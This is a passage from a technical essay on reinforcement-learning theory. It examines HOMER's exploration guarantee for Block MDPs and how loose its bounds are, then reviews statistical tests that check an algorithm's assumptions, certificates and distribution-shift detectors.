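The classifier produces a decoder because it can only do well if its codes reflect the latent states. Write T(x′ | x, a) for the probability of x′ after x and a, and ρ(x′) for the overall probability of x′ in the data. Real transitions and impostors are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the best possible prediction is

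P(real | x, a, x′) = T(x′ | x, a) / [T(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′)].

In the lock, suppose the cover consists of one policy that always stays in the good positions and one that always jams. After a random press, the lock is then in a good position in one transition out of 20 and jammed in the other 19. The formula gives these probabilities that a transition is real:

| Position and button before | Next observation from either good position | Next observation from the jammed position |
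|---|---|---|
| Good position, right button | 0.95 | 0 |
| Good position, wrong button | 0 | 0.51 |
| Jammed, any button | 0 | 0.51 |

If the decoder gave good and jammed positions the same code, the classifier would make the same prediction in both columns and would often be wrong. The two good positions share a column, so they may safely share a code, because a policy that makes one of them more likely makes the other more likely in the same proportion. Misra and colleagues call such observations *backward kinematically inseparable*. The agent still needs to press a different button next in each of the two positions, but HOMER's policies can learn the difference because they act on the raw observations rather than the codes.

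For the fourth step, HOMER uses an existing method called policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), which gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen code. PSDP learns the last action first. It follows the cover to the step before, tries random buttons, and learns which one works best for each observation. It then learns the action before that, with the later action fixed, and so on back to the start. It has to go all the way back because the best route to a new state need not extend the best route to any earlier state.

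When the cover is complete, HOMER runs PSDP once more with the real reward.

### The theorem and its conditions

HOMER's theorem applies to any Block MDP that meets the conditions below. With probability at least 1 − δ, HOMER returns two things. One is a policy cover that, for every latent state, includes a policy reaching it at least half as often as the best policy could. The other is a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the class. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, the number of episodes is

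N⁸A⁴H/η³ + N⁶AH·ln|Φ|/η³ + (N⁵H⁴A/η² + N²H³A/ε²)·ln|Π|.

Here A is the number of actions, N is the number of codes, and η is a lower limit on how reachable the states are. |Φ| is the number of candidate decoders and |Π| is the number of candidate policies for a single step. The number of possible observations doesn't appear, so a larger image doesn't increase the bound unless it requires larger classes of decoders or policies.

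| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Disjoint observations | No observation can come from two latent states. |
| Reachability | For every latent state, some policy reaches it with probability at least η. |
| Enough codes | N is at least the number of latent states that the data can tell apart. |
| Realizability | The class of classifiers contains the best-prediction function given above. |
| Policy completeness | Whatever policy the agent follows later, the policy class contains a rule that picks the best action now, for every observation. This must hold for the real reward and for every reward HOMER might set itself while exploring. |
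| Solvers | The developer can find the best classifier and the best one-step policy for a given set of data. |

The developer has to supply N and η without seeing the latent states. Overestimating N or underestimating η keeps the guarantee valid but requires more samples, since doubling N multiplies the N⁵ term by 32. If N is too low or η too high, the guarantee doesn't apply. N also has to count the states of anything in the background that changes on its own, such as passing traffic, which is why exogenous noise can defeat HOMER.

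Policy completeness requires more than that the class contain the best policy. The class must also contain a best response to every bad policy the agent might follow later. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post by the theorist Gene Li, calls the corresponding condition on value functions strange because adding a single function to a class can break it. Adding a policy can likewise break policy completeness, since the class may lack a best response to the new policy. Switching to a larger neural network could therefore, in principle, lose the guarantee. In a Block MDP, however, the best immediate action depends only on the current latent state, so a class that can express every mapping from latent states to actions is always complete.

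The solvers affect computing time rather than the number of episodes, because a developer without them could in principle try every member of each class. That search would take too long to be practical, so the solvers are still a real condition. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) constructs Block MDPs in which exploration is computationally harder than the matching regression problem, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. Even a perfect solver for that regression problem would therefore not make reinforcement learning efficient in general. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) shows that a solver for regression on two observations at once is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration without rewards in Block MDPs. HOMER's classifier also works on pairs of observations, so HOMER assumes the right kind of solver,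 though the developer's software may still fail to find the best classifier.

The theorem covers many environments besides the lock. An environment that meets the conditions could have forty latent states at each step, sound recordings instead of images, and any pattern of transitions among the states.

However, "best" always refers to the reward as the developer wrote it. Suppose a fault in the lock's sensor makes it report that the lock is open after one odd sequence of presses, when the lock is still shut. An agent that explores badly will probably never find this sequence, but HOMER will, because it learns to reach every latent state. A policy that triggers the fault every time satisfies the theorem just as well as one that opens the lock. If the developer notices the fault, they can correct the reward and repeat only the final run of PSDP, since the exploration phase ignores the real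 reward, provided the policy class is complete for the new reward too.

### What happened in the experiment

Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with PPO and A2C, another widely used algorithm, on locks of increasing length. They also gave PPO and A2C an exploration bonus called random network distillation. It trains one neural network to predict the outputs of another and gives the agent extra reward where the prediction is poor, which usually means the observation is unfamiliar. Each method had up to 10 million episodes to find a policy with at least half the value of the best one.

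| Method | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 3 presses |
| A2C and PPO with the exploration bonus | 25 presses |
| HOMER | 100 presses, the longest tested |

PCID, an earlier provable algorithm, solved none of the locks, which violate one of its assumptions.

HOMER also recovered the structure of the lock almost perfectly, making only one mistake in grouping observations into states over the 100 steps. At step 8 it merged the two good positions, but this was correct, because both happened to need the same button there and no data could have told them apart.

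The failure of plain A2C and PPO is unsurprising, since neither explores systematically. The comparison with the exploration bonus is more informative, but tuning complicates it. Misra and colleagues found that the size of the bonus mattered a lot. They chose it by running A2C on locks of 6, 12 and 25 presses, then kept it for the longer ones. The bonus methods succeeded up to 25 presses and failed at 50 and 100, so some of the failure may be due to tuning. HOMER's settings also suited the lock, since its implementation used exactly the numbers of codes the lock needs, two for the next observation and three for the previous one.

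### What the guarantee costs

For the 100-press lock, N = 3, H = 100, A = 10 and η = 1/2. The N⁵ term in the formula is then

N⁵H⁴A/η² = 243 × 10⁸ × 10 × 4 ≈ 10¹².

This is about a hundred thousand times the experiment's cap of 10 million episodes. Running that many would take about thirty years at a thousand episodes a second.

The actual requirement is much larger, because this figure leaves out constants and logarithms. The proof multiplies the term by 1,024 and by a logarithm that is at least 14 for δ = 0.05, even with only one policy in the class, which gives more than 10¹⁶ episodes. The logarithm is larger for a realistic policy class. Each one-step policy in the experiment has 1,280 numbers, and if each number takes 32 bits, ln|Π| is about 28,000 and the total is close to 3 × 10¹⁹ episodes.

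A reader also has to check what N counts. For the lock, N = 3 is a fair reading as long as the other conditions hold with three codes, because the proof deals with one step at a time and needs only enough codes for the states at that step. As stated, though, the theorem requires N to be at least the number of distinguishable states in the whole environment, and the paper's definitions treat observations at different steps as distinguishable. N might then have to be as large as 299, which would make the N⁵ term about 10²² and the N⁸ term, which was small before, about 5 × 10²⁶.

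HOMER solved the lock within 10 million episodes, far fewer than 10¹⁶. The theorem gives a number of episodes that is always enough, even in the worst environment that meets its conditions. Misra and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the exponents. Sharper results exist, but mainly for simpler environments. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that mostly covers environments with a small, visible set of states, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report that sharp and complete results are still available only in relatively basic settings.

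The bound is too loose to predict how much data a developer will need, but it does rule out exponential growth. Doubling the number of presses multiplies the N⁵ term by only 32. Rare states are likely to be a problem, since a tenfold drop in η multiplies two of the terms by a thousand. These exponents come from an upper bound, though, so the data actually needed may grow more slowly.

The theorem gives no assurance at the sample sizes people use in practice. The experiment used 20,000 episodes to learn each action of a policy. With that number, the proof's upper bound on the final policy's shortfall is more than 100, but the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway because values lie between 0 and 1. This also complicates Misra's claim about diagnosis, because a run of this size could fail even if every assumption about the environment were true.

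### The code is not the algorithm in the proof

The tested program differs from the analysed algorithm in more than its sample sizes. The required numbers below are for N = 3, η = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, and they would be higher for classes of realistic size.

| | Algorithm in the proof | Tested code |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for each classifier | At least 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 real transitions and 10,000 impostors |
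| Episodes for each one-step policy problem | About 5 × 10¹¹ | 20,000 |
| Impostors | Each uses a separate, independent transition | Recombined from the same 10,000 transitions |
| Classifier | One model that reduces both observations to codes | Two models, each reducing one observation to codes |
| Training objective | Squared error | Cross-entropy, a standard objective for classification |
| One-step policies | Chosen by maximising a weighted average of observed rewards | Chosen by predicting the reward of each action and taking the best |
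| Exploration policies | PSDP back to the first step | A greedy search that adds one action to an existing policy, with PSDP if that fails |

Most of these changes are sensible, and the greedy search saves many episodes because it can reuse the transitions from the classifier. If the search succeeded at every step, and the final run of PSDP also used 20,000 episodes per step, the 100-press lock would take about three million episodes in total. But the proof doesn't cover the modified program. For instance, the proof requires independent training examples, and recombining transitions makes them dependent. The experiment is good evidence that the idea behind HOMER works on this lock, but it doesn't test the theorem.

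The lock may not strictly be a Block MDP. Its Gaussian noise can in principle turn any observation into any other, so the observations of different states overlap. The paper gives the noise a variance of 0.1. With that much noise, even an ideal observer would confuse the two good positions about 1.3% of the time, and no policy could open the lock in more than about a third of attempts. HOMER did much better, so the real noise was presumably smaller. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead, an ideal observer would confuse the positions about once in a trillion observations, and the overlap would make no practical difference.

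### Why the conditions cannot simply be dropped

In general, nobody can prove the same result without these demanding conditions. Chaudhry and Ren explain why with a binary tree in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade. Each action leads left or right, and only one of the 2ᴴ leaves has a reward. As with the blank lock in the previous section, nothing hints at the right sequence, so with A actions the number of attempts needed grows like Aᴴ. An algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng from 2000 achieves roughly this rate without any assumptions about the environment.

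If the agent can see which branch it is on, the tree is a Block MDP and HOMER's theorem applies. But the number of latent states doubles with each step, so N must be enormous, which makes the bound enormous too. A guarantee can therefore cover an environment and still be useless there. This one is useful only when the number of latent states is small.

The assumption of disjoint observations rules out a different kind of hard case, such as the blank lock. The reachability assumption is less fundamental. A state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes can add at most a millionth to any policy's value, so an algorithm could ignore it with little loss. The assumption seems to come from HOMER's analysis rather than from the problem itself.

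The conditions on the model classes are harder to avoid. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that PSDP, which HOMER relies on, can fail when the policy class contains the best policy but is not complete. The paper also shows that if a learner has a class of policies but no class of candidate decoders, the number of samples it needs can grow out of proportion to how hard the environment is to explore. This can happen even if the policy class is complete and a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state. All of the paper's hard examples are Block MDPs, so having few latent states and disjoint observations is not enough. These results do not apply to HOMER because the developer supplies a class of decoders that contains a suitable one.

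Krishnamurthy and colleagues found an algorithm for Block MDPs that needs neither the decoders nor policy completeness. It must be able to return to any state it has already seen and to start episodes from a distribution that covers the states well. A developer with a good simulator may be able to arrange this, but a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier state.

### Similar environments are not enough

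Developers often hope for a simpler condition, that the new environment resembles those where the method has already worked. This can be enough if the resemblance is very close. If two environments have the same transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, the value of any policy differs by at most 0.01 between them. A policy that is nearly optimal in one is therefore nearly optimal in the other. This is a case of the simulation lemma, a classical result.

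Malik, Li and Ravikumar showed in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that small differences between environments can make generalization intractable. They constructed families of environments with the same states, actions and transitions, in which the rewards differ by order 1/H at each step, or roughly 0.01 for a horizon of 100. A single policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, and an efficient algorithm can solve any one of them. Yet finding a policy that does well on average across the family can take on the order of Aᴴ or 2ᵈ queries, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. This holds even if the agent can sample any number of environments and query any state. The environments form a tree like Kakade's, and the small differences in reward are enough to make the shared policy hard to find among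 its branches.

Malik and colleagues also found that the problem becomes tractable under a stronger condition, which requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never visit. They proved this only for environments with the same deterministic transitions, an assumption they describe as very restrictive in practice. Their algorithm also needs many samples. For a horizon of 100, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it samples about ten million environments for each step.

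In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how much an agent can gain from training in other environments drawn from the same distribution. If the agent cannot learn in the new environment, then for some families of environments every fixed policy falls short of the best policy for the new environment by at least 0.5 on average, out of a maximum of 1. This happens when different environments require opposite actions and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that can still find a policy with the best average over the distribution, using a reasonable number of training environments.

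If the agent can keep learning in the new environment, it can eventually find the best policy there, so the question is how much reward it loses while learning. Ye and colleagues constructed a family of environments in which prior training hardly helps in the long run. Even an agent that knows the distribution of environments exactly can reduce its total loss by at most a factor of 16 as the number of episodes grows without limit. They conjecture that the true factor could be close to 1, which would mean almost no reduction. The agent's prior knowledge stays fixed while its experience of the new environment grows, so the prior knowledge matters less and less.

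Prior training can help a great deal when the number of episodes is limited, as it usually is in a hospital. Ye and colleagues' algorithm first collects a small set of policies that between them do well in most training environments, then eliminates the unsuitable ones in the new environment. The bound on its loss depends on how varied the environments are, not on the number of states and actions. But this guarantee holds only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments.

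## Checking the assumptions before and during use

Before relying on a theorem in a new environment, a developer can check its conditions against data, such as logs from the current system or a few thousand trial episodes. The table lists five common assumptions in a sensible order for checking, since most of the later tests work only if the earlier assumptions hold. Shi's lecture slides, *From Theory to Practice*, cover the Markov property, constant dynamics and hidden confounding in the same order.

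| Assumption | What it means | Can data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Given the current observation and action, earlier events do not help to predict what comes next. | Yes |
| Constant dynamics | The same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each outcome. | Yes for the past, no for the future |
| Adequate model class | The models can represent the functions that the algorithm has to learn. | Yes, in situations that the data include |
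| Coverage | The data include the situations that the new policy would meet. | Yes, if the developer can work out where the policy would go |
| No hidden confounding | No unrecorded cause influenced both past actions and their outcomes. | Usually not |

A "yes" means only that data can provide evidence against the assumption. No test can confirm the assumption, because a violation may be too small to detect or may occur where there are no data.

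HOMER requires versions of the first three assumptions. Coverage and hidden confounding matter mainly for algorithms that learn from existing records, whereas HOMER gathers its own data and chooses its own actions.

### The Markov property

The Markov property fails when the current observation leaves out something relevant that happened earlier. The best policy may then need to remember the past. In a Block MDP, the current observation determines the latent state, so the Markov property holds. Evidence that it fails is therefore also evidence against HOMER's condition that no observation can come from two latent states.

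Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test that works on recorded data. If the property holds, the past and the future are independent once we know the current observation and action. The test looks for a remaining connection:

1. Train one model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Train another to work backwards from them to the previous observation and action.
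2. Compute the errors of both models on recordings that were not part of their training data.
3. Multiply each forward error by the matching backward error and average the products. If the Markov property holds, the average should be close to zero.
4. Repeat this for many random functions of the observations and for longer gaps in time. Compare the largest average with what chance alone would produce.

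The random functions let the test detect changes in the whole distribution of the next observation, including its spread, not only its mean. The expected product is zero if either model is exactly right, so small errors in both have little effect on it.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hourly observation recorded blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. They started with one hour of history and added more until the test no longer rejected the Markov property. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the property holds. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Only the last exceeded their cut-off of 0.01, so they chose four hours.

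Four hours of history also gave the policy with the best estimated value of the ten lengths tried, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour. But eight hours did almost as well, at −54.85, and a p-value of 0.068 from six patients is weak evidence that four hours are enough.

They also tried the test on a task in which no fixed length of history suffices. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. At a significance level of 10%, the test detected that the history was insufficient in well over half of the simulated datasets in almost all settings, but still missed this fairly often. It did better with more episodes.

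The test assumes that the actions in the data depend only on the current observation, which rules out data from an operator who also acts on memory. The hypothesis it tests also includes constant dynamics, so a rejection may be due to drift rather than missing memory.

A test of the Markov property also cannot detect a dependence that never shows up in the data. A million episodes of random presses on the blank twelve-press lock from the second section will almost certainly contain only blank screens and zero rewards. These data would then pass any such test, even though whether the last press opens the lock depends on all the earlier ones.

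### Constant dynamics

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests for drift using the optimal Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. The best action in any situation is the one with the highest Q.

For each candidate date, the test estimates Q separately from the data before it and the data after it. It takes the largest difference between the two estimates over all dates, giving less weight to dates near either end, and uses simulation to work out how large a difference chance would produce.

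The test can detect sudden and gradual changes, though gradual ones were harder to find in simulations. Estimates near either end of the record use little data, so Li and colleagues excluded the first and last 10% of possible change dates in their simulations. The test may therefore miss a recent change, which is the kind that matters most to a developer about to deploy a policy. In one simulation, it also gave too many false alarms when the data began at a change, because the first few observations after a change were unusual.

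A rejection doesn't always require a new policy. If every reward doubled, Q would double too, but the best actions would stay the same. The test also assumes the Markov property, which is a reason to check that property first.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent first-year doctors messages encouraging them to be active. They looked for changes in the first 22 weeks of data and used the remaining four weeks to estimate how well the resulting policies would work. They found a change among emergency doctors, signs of at least two changes among paediatricians, and none among doctors in family practice.

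For the emergency doctors, a policy learned only from data after the change led to an estimated 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all the data. For the paediatricians, using all the data was better by about 40 to 110 steps a day, apparently because conditions after their latest change resembled those before the earlier one. Discarding all data from before the latest change is therefore not always right.

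None of this shows that next month will be like this one. A developer who needs that assumption has to justify it from knowledge of the environment and keep checking it after deployment.

### The model class

Many algorithms learn Q by working backwards from the last action of an episode. At each step they fit a function f to the reward plus the value of the next situation. The *Bellman backup* of a function f for the next step is the average of this target:

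(Bf)(s, a) = E[ r + max f(s′, a′) | s, a ],

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the next action a′.

A model class is *realizable* if it contains the optimal Q-function for every step. It is *Bellman complete* if the backup of every function in the class is also in the class. Completeness matters because each fitted function is used to compute the target for the step before, so a backup outside the class causes an error that later fits may compound. HOMER's policy completeness is a similar condition for policies.

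Steier proposes a Bellman residual test for both conditions, using models that are linear in a chosen set of features:

1. Collect episodes under a random or otherwise varied policy.
2. Split them into training data and held-out data.
3. Starting with the last step and working backwards, fit f to the targets by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.
4. On the held-out data, compute the residual at each step, which is the difference between f(s, a) and the target r + max f(s′, a′).
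5. Average the squared residuals at each step.
6. Pass the class if every average is at most ε², where ε is the error the developer can accept.

Steier interprets large residuals at every step as a failure of realizability. If the residuals are small at late steps but grow towards the start of the episode, a failure of completeness is more likely. Small residuals on the training data and large ones on held-out data suggest overfitting.

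These readings can mislead when transitions or rewards are random. The Bellman equation concerns the average target, but the test uses the single outcome that happened to occur. Write y for that target. Then the expected squared residual is

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − Bf_next)²] + E[Var(y | s, a)],

where f_next is the function fitted to the next step. The first term on the right measures how badly f fits the backup. The other is noise that no model class can remove.

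Suppose an episode consists of one action, which earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. The correct prediction is 0.5, so every residual has size 0.5 and the mean squared residual is 0.25. With ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.0025, so even a perfect model's mean squared residual is 100 times the limit. If early steps are more random than late ones, the residuals will be larger near the start of the episode, as they would be if completeness failed.

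A developer with a simulator can avoid this by sampling two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, for the same situation and action. The average of (f − y₁)(f − y₂) contains no noise term because the two random errors are independent. Without a simulator, the developer can fit a much more flexible model to the same targets and compare the errors on held-out data. If the flexible model does clearly better, the original class is too limited. If it does no better, either the original class is adequate or both are too limited. The same idea works for HOMER's number of codes, N. If a classifier with more codes predicts held-out transitions better, N was probably too low.

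An inadequate class can also pass the test. Suppose the toy lock from the first section is extended to 100 presses and the data are collected by pressing at random. Every recorded episode ends in a jam and a reward of 0.1, so features that show only whether the lock is jammed will fit the data almost perfectly, with residuals close to zero. But these features are the same in both good positions, so they cannot represent the optimal Q-function. The test also checks only the functions it fits, whereas completeness is a condition on every function in the class.

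### Coverage

When an algorithm learns from fixed records, those records must include the situations that the new policy would meet. If the policy that produced the records never reached a situation, they contain no direct information about what to do there. No algorithm can reliably learn what to do there unless the developer assumes something about how that situation resembles others.

Steier's coverage gate checks each step of the episode separately:

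1. Simulate the new policy in a model learned from the data.
2. Train a classifier to tell situations and actions in the records from those in the simulation.
3. Use the classifier to give each record a weight w, an estimate of how many times more common that situation and action would be under the new policy. Cut very large weights down to a chosen maximum.
4. Compute the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². If 100 out of 10,000 records have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0, it is 100.
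5. Find the 99th percentile of the weights. If it is high, a few records dominate the estimate.
6. Compute the *leverage* of each record, which measures how much the fitted model depends on that record alone. A value near 1 means that there are almost no similar records.

In Steier's worked example, an agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid for 30 steps. A cautious learning algorithm produces a new policy from 5,000 episodes of data collected with a random policy.

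| Measure | Needed to pass | With 5,000 random episodes | After 200 more episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effective sample size | At least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th-percentile weight | At most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th-percentile leverage | At most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The original data fail all three checks, so the developer should not deploy the policy. The developer then collects 200 more episodes by running the new policy with occasional random actions, and the enlarged dataset passes.

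Steier concludes that 200 targeted episodes can do more than thousands of random ones. But adding such episodes improves the weights almost automatically. If the developer ran the new policy without any random actions, the 200 episodes would make up 1/26 of the enlarged dataset, so no weight could exceed 26 and the effective sample size would be at least 200, whatever the old data contained. Collecting them also means trying the policy in 200 real episodes, which someone working from patient records may be hoping to avoid.

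The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it, since Steier reports no new data or code. The leverage figure also looks too high. If every combination of cell and move has its own feature, a combination that occurs n times at a given step has a leverage of 1/(n + λ), where λ is the small penalty in ridge regression. A leverage of 0.81 therefore means that the combination occurred only once at that step. At least 250 of the 5,000 records would have to contain such combinations, but a grid with 100 cells and the usual four moves would produce at most about 147 such records on average.

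Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults, not sharp theoretical limits, and advises stricter ones where more is at stake. Some of the defaults are lenient. In the grid, a combination that occurs only twice would pass the leverage check. If the developer caps all weights at 30 or less, the 99th-percentile check will always pass.

A more serious problem is that the gate computes all three measures only on the recorded situations. Suppose the new policy would spend half its time in situations like those in the records and the other half in situations the records don't cover. Every record then has a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size equals the full number of records, the largest weight is 0.5, and the leverages can be low, so the policy can pass the gate. A developer can catch this by checking that the average weight is close to 1. Steier also suggests plotting where the old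 and new policies go, which would show the missing coverage, but the pass rule doesn't include this plot. All of these checks depend on the learned model being right about where the new policy would go.

### Hidden confounding

Suppose a machine has two buttons and a light, and the records leave out the light. The light is on half the time. A past operator always pressed the left button when the light was on and the right when it was off. In the records, the left button always earned 1 and the right button always earned 0.

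The left button may earn the reward, or the buttons may do nothing and the machine may give the reward whenever the light is on. The records would be identical in both cases, so all the earlier checks pass, and collecting more records of the same kind won't show which explanation is true. Yet a policy that always presses left has a value of 1 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second.

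The developer can rule out hidden confounding by controlling how the data are collected. In the Intern Health Study, the researchers randomised the activity messages, sending one with a probability of one in four each week, so no hidden cause could have influenced both the messages and the doctors' activity. With existing records, the developer has to ask how people chose the actions and what they could see that the records omit.

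If hidden confounding remains possible, Steier recommends *sensitivity analysis*. The developer assumes a limit on how strong the hidden cause could be and computes the range of policy values consistent with the data. In the example, without such a limit, pressing left when the light is off could earn anything from 0 to 1 on average, so the policy's value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the developer assumes that pressing left when the light is off earns at least 0.6 on average, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1. The developer cannot tell from the data whether that assumption is reasonable.

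Steier also describes methods that use recorded stand-ins for the hidden cause. These methods can give valid ranges too, but only under further assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to the hidden cause.

### Algorithms that report when their assumptions fail

The tests described so far are separate from the algorithms, so an environment might pass all of them and the developer might still get a bad policy. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) proposed combining tests with learning algorithms, which later researchers call *testable learning*. They studied classification, where an algorithm learns from labelled examples, some of which may be mislabelled.

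Their method pairs a learning algorithm with a tester that must meet two requirements:

- Whatever the source of the data, it is unlikely that the tester accepts them and the learner then returns a classifier that breaks its guarantee.
- If the assumption is true, the tester probably accepts.

If the tester accepts, the user can therefore trust the result without knowing whether the assumption is exactly true. The tester may accept data that violate the assumption, provided the learner still succeeds on them.

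Checking only what a proof requires can be much easier than checking the full assumption. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan studied halfspaces, classifiers that divide the data with a flat surface. Fast algorithms for this problem assume that the examples follow a Gaussian distribution, which no finite sample can fully establish. But the proof that the learner works only requires certain averages of the data, such as the means, variances and some higher powers, to be close to their Gaussian values, so the tester checks those. With n measurements per example, the tester and learner together take time roughly n to the power of 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for the best ordinary algorithm. A follow-up paper the same year reduced the exponent to 1/ε².

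For some problems, testing takes far more time than learning. One example is learning monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. An ordinary algorithm that assumes uniformly distributed inputs takes time exponential in √n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any pair of tester and learner needs time exponential in n.

By November 2026, researchers had extended the idea from learning to *property testing*, where an algorithm only decides whether data have a certain form. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto et al., 2026) presents a tester that decides whether a halfspace could have produced the labels. It returns "Accept", "Reject" or "Tantrum", the last meaning that the data do not follow the expected Gaussian distribution. An "Accept" or "Reject" is trustworthy with probability at least 3/4 for any distribution, and the tester rarely returns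 "Tantrum" if the data are Gaussian.

If the tester can query the label of any point, it needs on the order of n^(2/3) queries. A tester that assumes nothing about the distribution needs roughly n. Ignoring constants, when n is a million, that is 10,000 queries instead of a million.

Both papers study examples that do not depend on the learner's actions, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a version for reinforcement learning. The blank lock shows why a full version for HOMER's assumptions would need an impractical number of episodes. Suppose the lock's screen shows only the number of the current press, and no sequence opens the lock. The lock then has one latent state per press and meets all of HOMER's conditions, so the tester must accept it.

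If one sequence does open the lock, HOMER's conditions fail. But for nearly every choice of that sequence, a million episodes will look exactly the same as before, so the tester will accept again and the learner will return a policy that almost certainly earns nothing. A practical version would have to guarantee less, for example by comparing its policy only with others that the data cover.

### Certificates for the next episode

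Some checks can continue while the agent is learning or working. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that report, before each episode, a range for the expected reward of the policy they will follow and an upper bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one.

Their algorithms explore by optimism. They estimate a model of the environment, compute the highest value that any policy could plausibly have, and follow the policy that reaches it. The same model also gives a lowest plausible value for that policy. If the two values are 0.95 and 0.80, the policy is at most 0.15 worse than the best one. A person can take over whenever this shortfall might be too large, for example when the agent has little experience with similar cases.

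With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate in the run is correct. An algorithm could achieve this by always reporting the largest possible shortfall, so Dann and colleagues also require a limit on the total reported shortfall or on how often the reported shortfalls exceed any given ε. The PAC-MDP theorems in the first section limit how often the agent does badly but don't show when, whereas the developer can see from a certificate, before an episode begins, how large the shortfall could be.

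Like HOMER's guarantee, the certificates cover only average reward. The algorithms also need a finite set of visible states, although the dynamics may depend linearly on known facts about each case. In Steier's grid example, a certificate of this kind puts the policy at most 0.12 below the best, within the developer's limit of 0.15.

Steier also suggests treating a rising certificate as a sign that the environment has changed. This is unreliable, because certificates assume constant dynamics. Their width depends largely on how often the agent has tried each action, so they may keep shrinking after a change.

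*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes a monitor that runs alongside a learning agent without affecting it. The monitor uses the recorded transitions to estimate the bias and standard deviation of the policy's value in each state. In a made-up example, an agent assigns police patrols to three areas over six shifts, and the monitor reports success once the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%. The monitor cannot compute these estimates until the agent has tried every action in every state. The patrol example has only 54 state-action combinations, but an agent that learns from camera images would never try them all.

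### A broken bound as an alarm

A developer who has a valid bound on a policy's performance can use it to detect changes in the environments. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained robots with a form of the second section's PAC-Bayes bound that applies to one fixed policy. If the policy does worse in use than the bound allows, the new environments probably come from a different distribution than the training environments.

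Let C̄ be the upper bound on the policy's average cost in environments like those in training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let δ be the chance that the bound is wrong. After n independent trials in new environments, the detector raises an alarm if

average cost > C̄ + √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n ).

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the trials, and the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. With a matching lower bound, the detector can report that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. If neither condition is met, it returns "unknown".

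Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate, and then gave it bowls. A detector with a false-alarm limit of 5% raised the alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. It also raised the alarm on the real robot when they spread the mugs over a range of 0.5 metres.

In simulated drone flights, this detector reacted only to changes that affected performance, while two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also reacted to changes that made no difference to the task. A developer who wants to know whether a policy still works will usually prefer a detector that ignores such changes.

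Small changes take more trials to detect than large ones. If the bound is 10% and the new failure rate is 20%, even the less strict of the paper's two detectors needs about 150 trials before an average result triggers it at the 5% level. A policy whose true failure rate rises from 3% to 9% is still within the bound, so the detectors are not designed to flag the change. A tighter bound makes it possible to detect smaller increases. The developer must also be able to observe the cost of each trial soon afterwards.

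The false-alarm limit applies when the number of trials is fixed in advance. A developer who checks after every trial has more chances of a false alarm and should divide δ′ by the number of planned checks. With ten checks, δ = 0.01 and a total δ′ of 0.04, the earliest possible alarm would come after the robot failed its first four attempts, instead of its first two.

An alarm doesn't identify what went wrong. The robot may be failing because the objects have changed, because its gripper has worn out, or because the original bound was wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

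## Tracing a failure to a violated assumption

Misra's second argument for provable algorithms is that they help developers find out why a method is failing. According to the post *HOMER*, if such an algorithm fails consistently, the failure "can be attributed to failure of at least one of its assumptions", so the developer can check the stated assumptions one by one.

### When a failure counts as evidence

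If all of a theorem's assumptions hold, a run misses its target with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a single failure may be bad luck, but three independent runs would all fail with probability at most 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 attempts. Three failures in twenty runs are much weaker evidence of a violated assumption, since at least that many would occur by chance with probability up to 7.5%. The word "consistently" in Misra's claim therefore matters.

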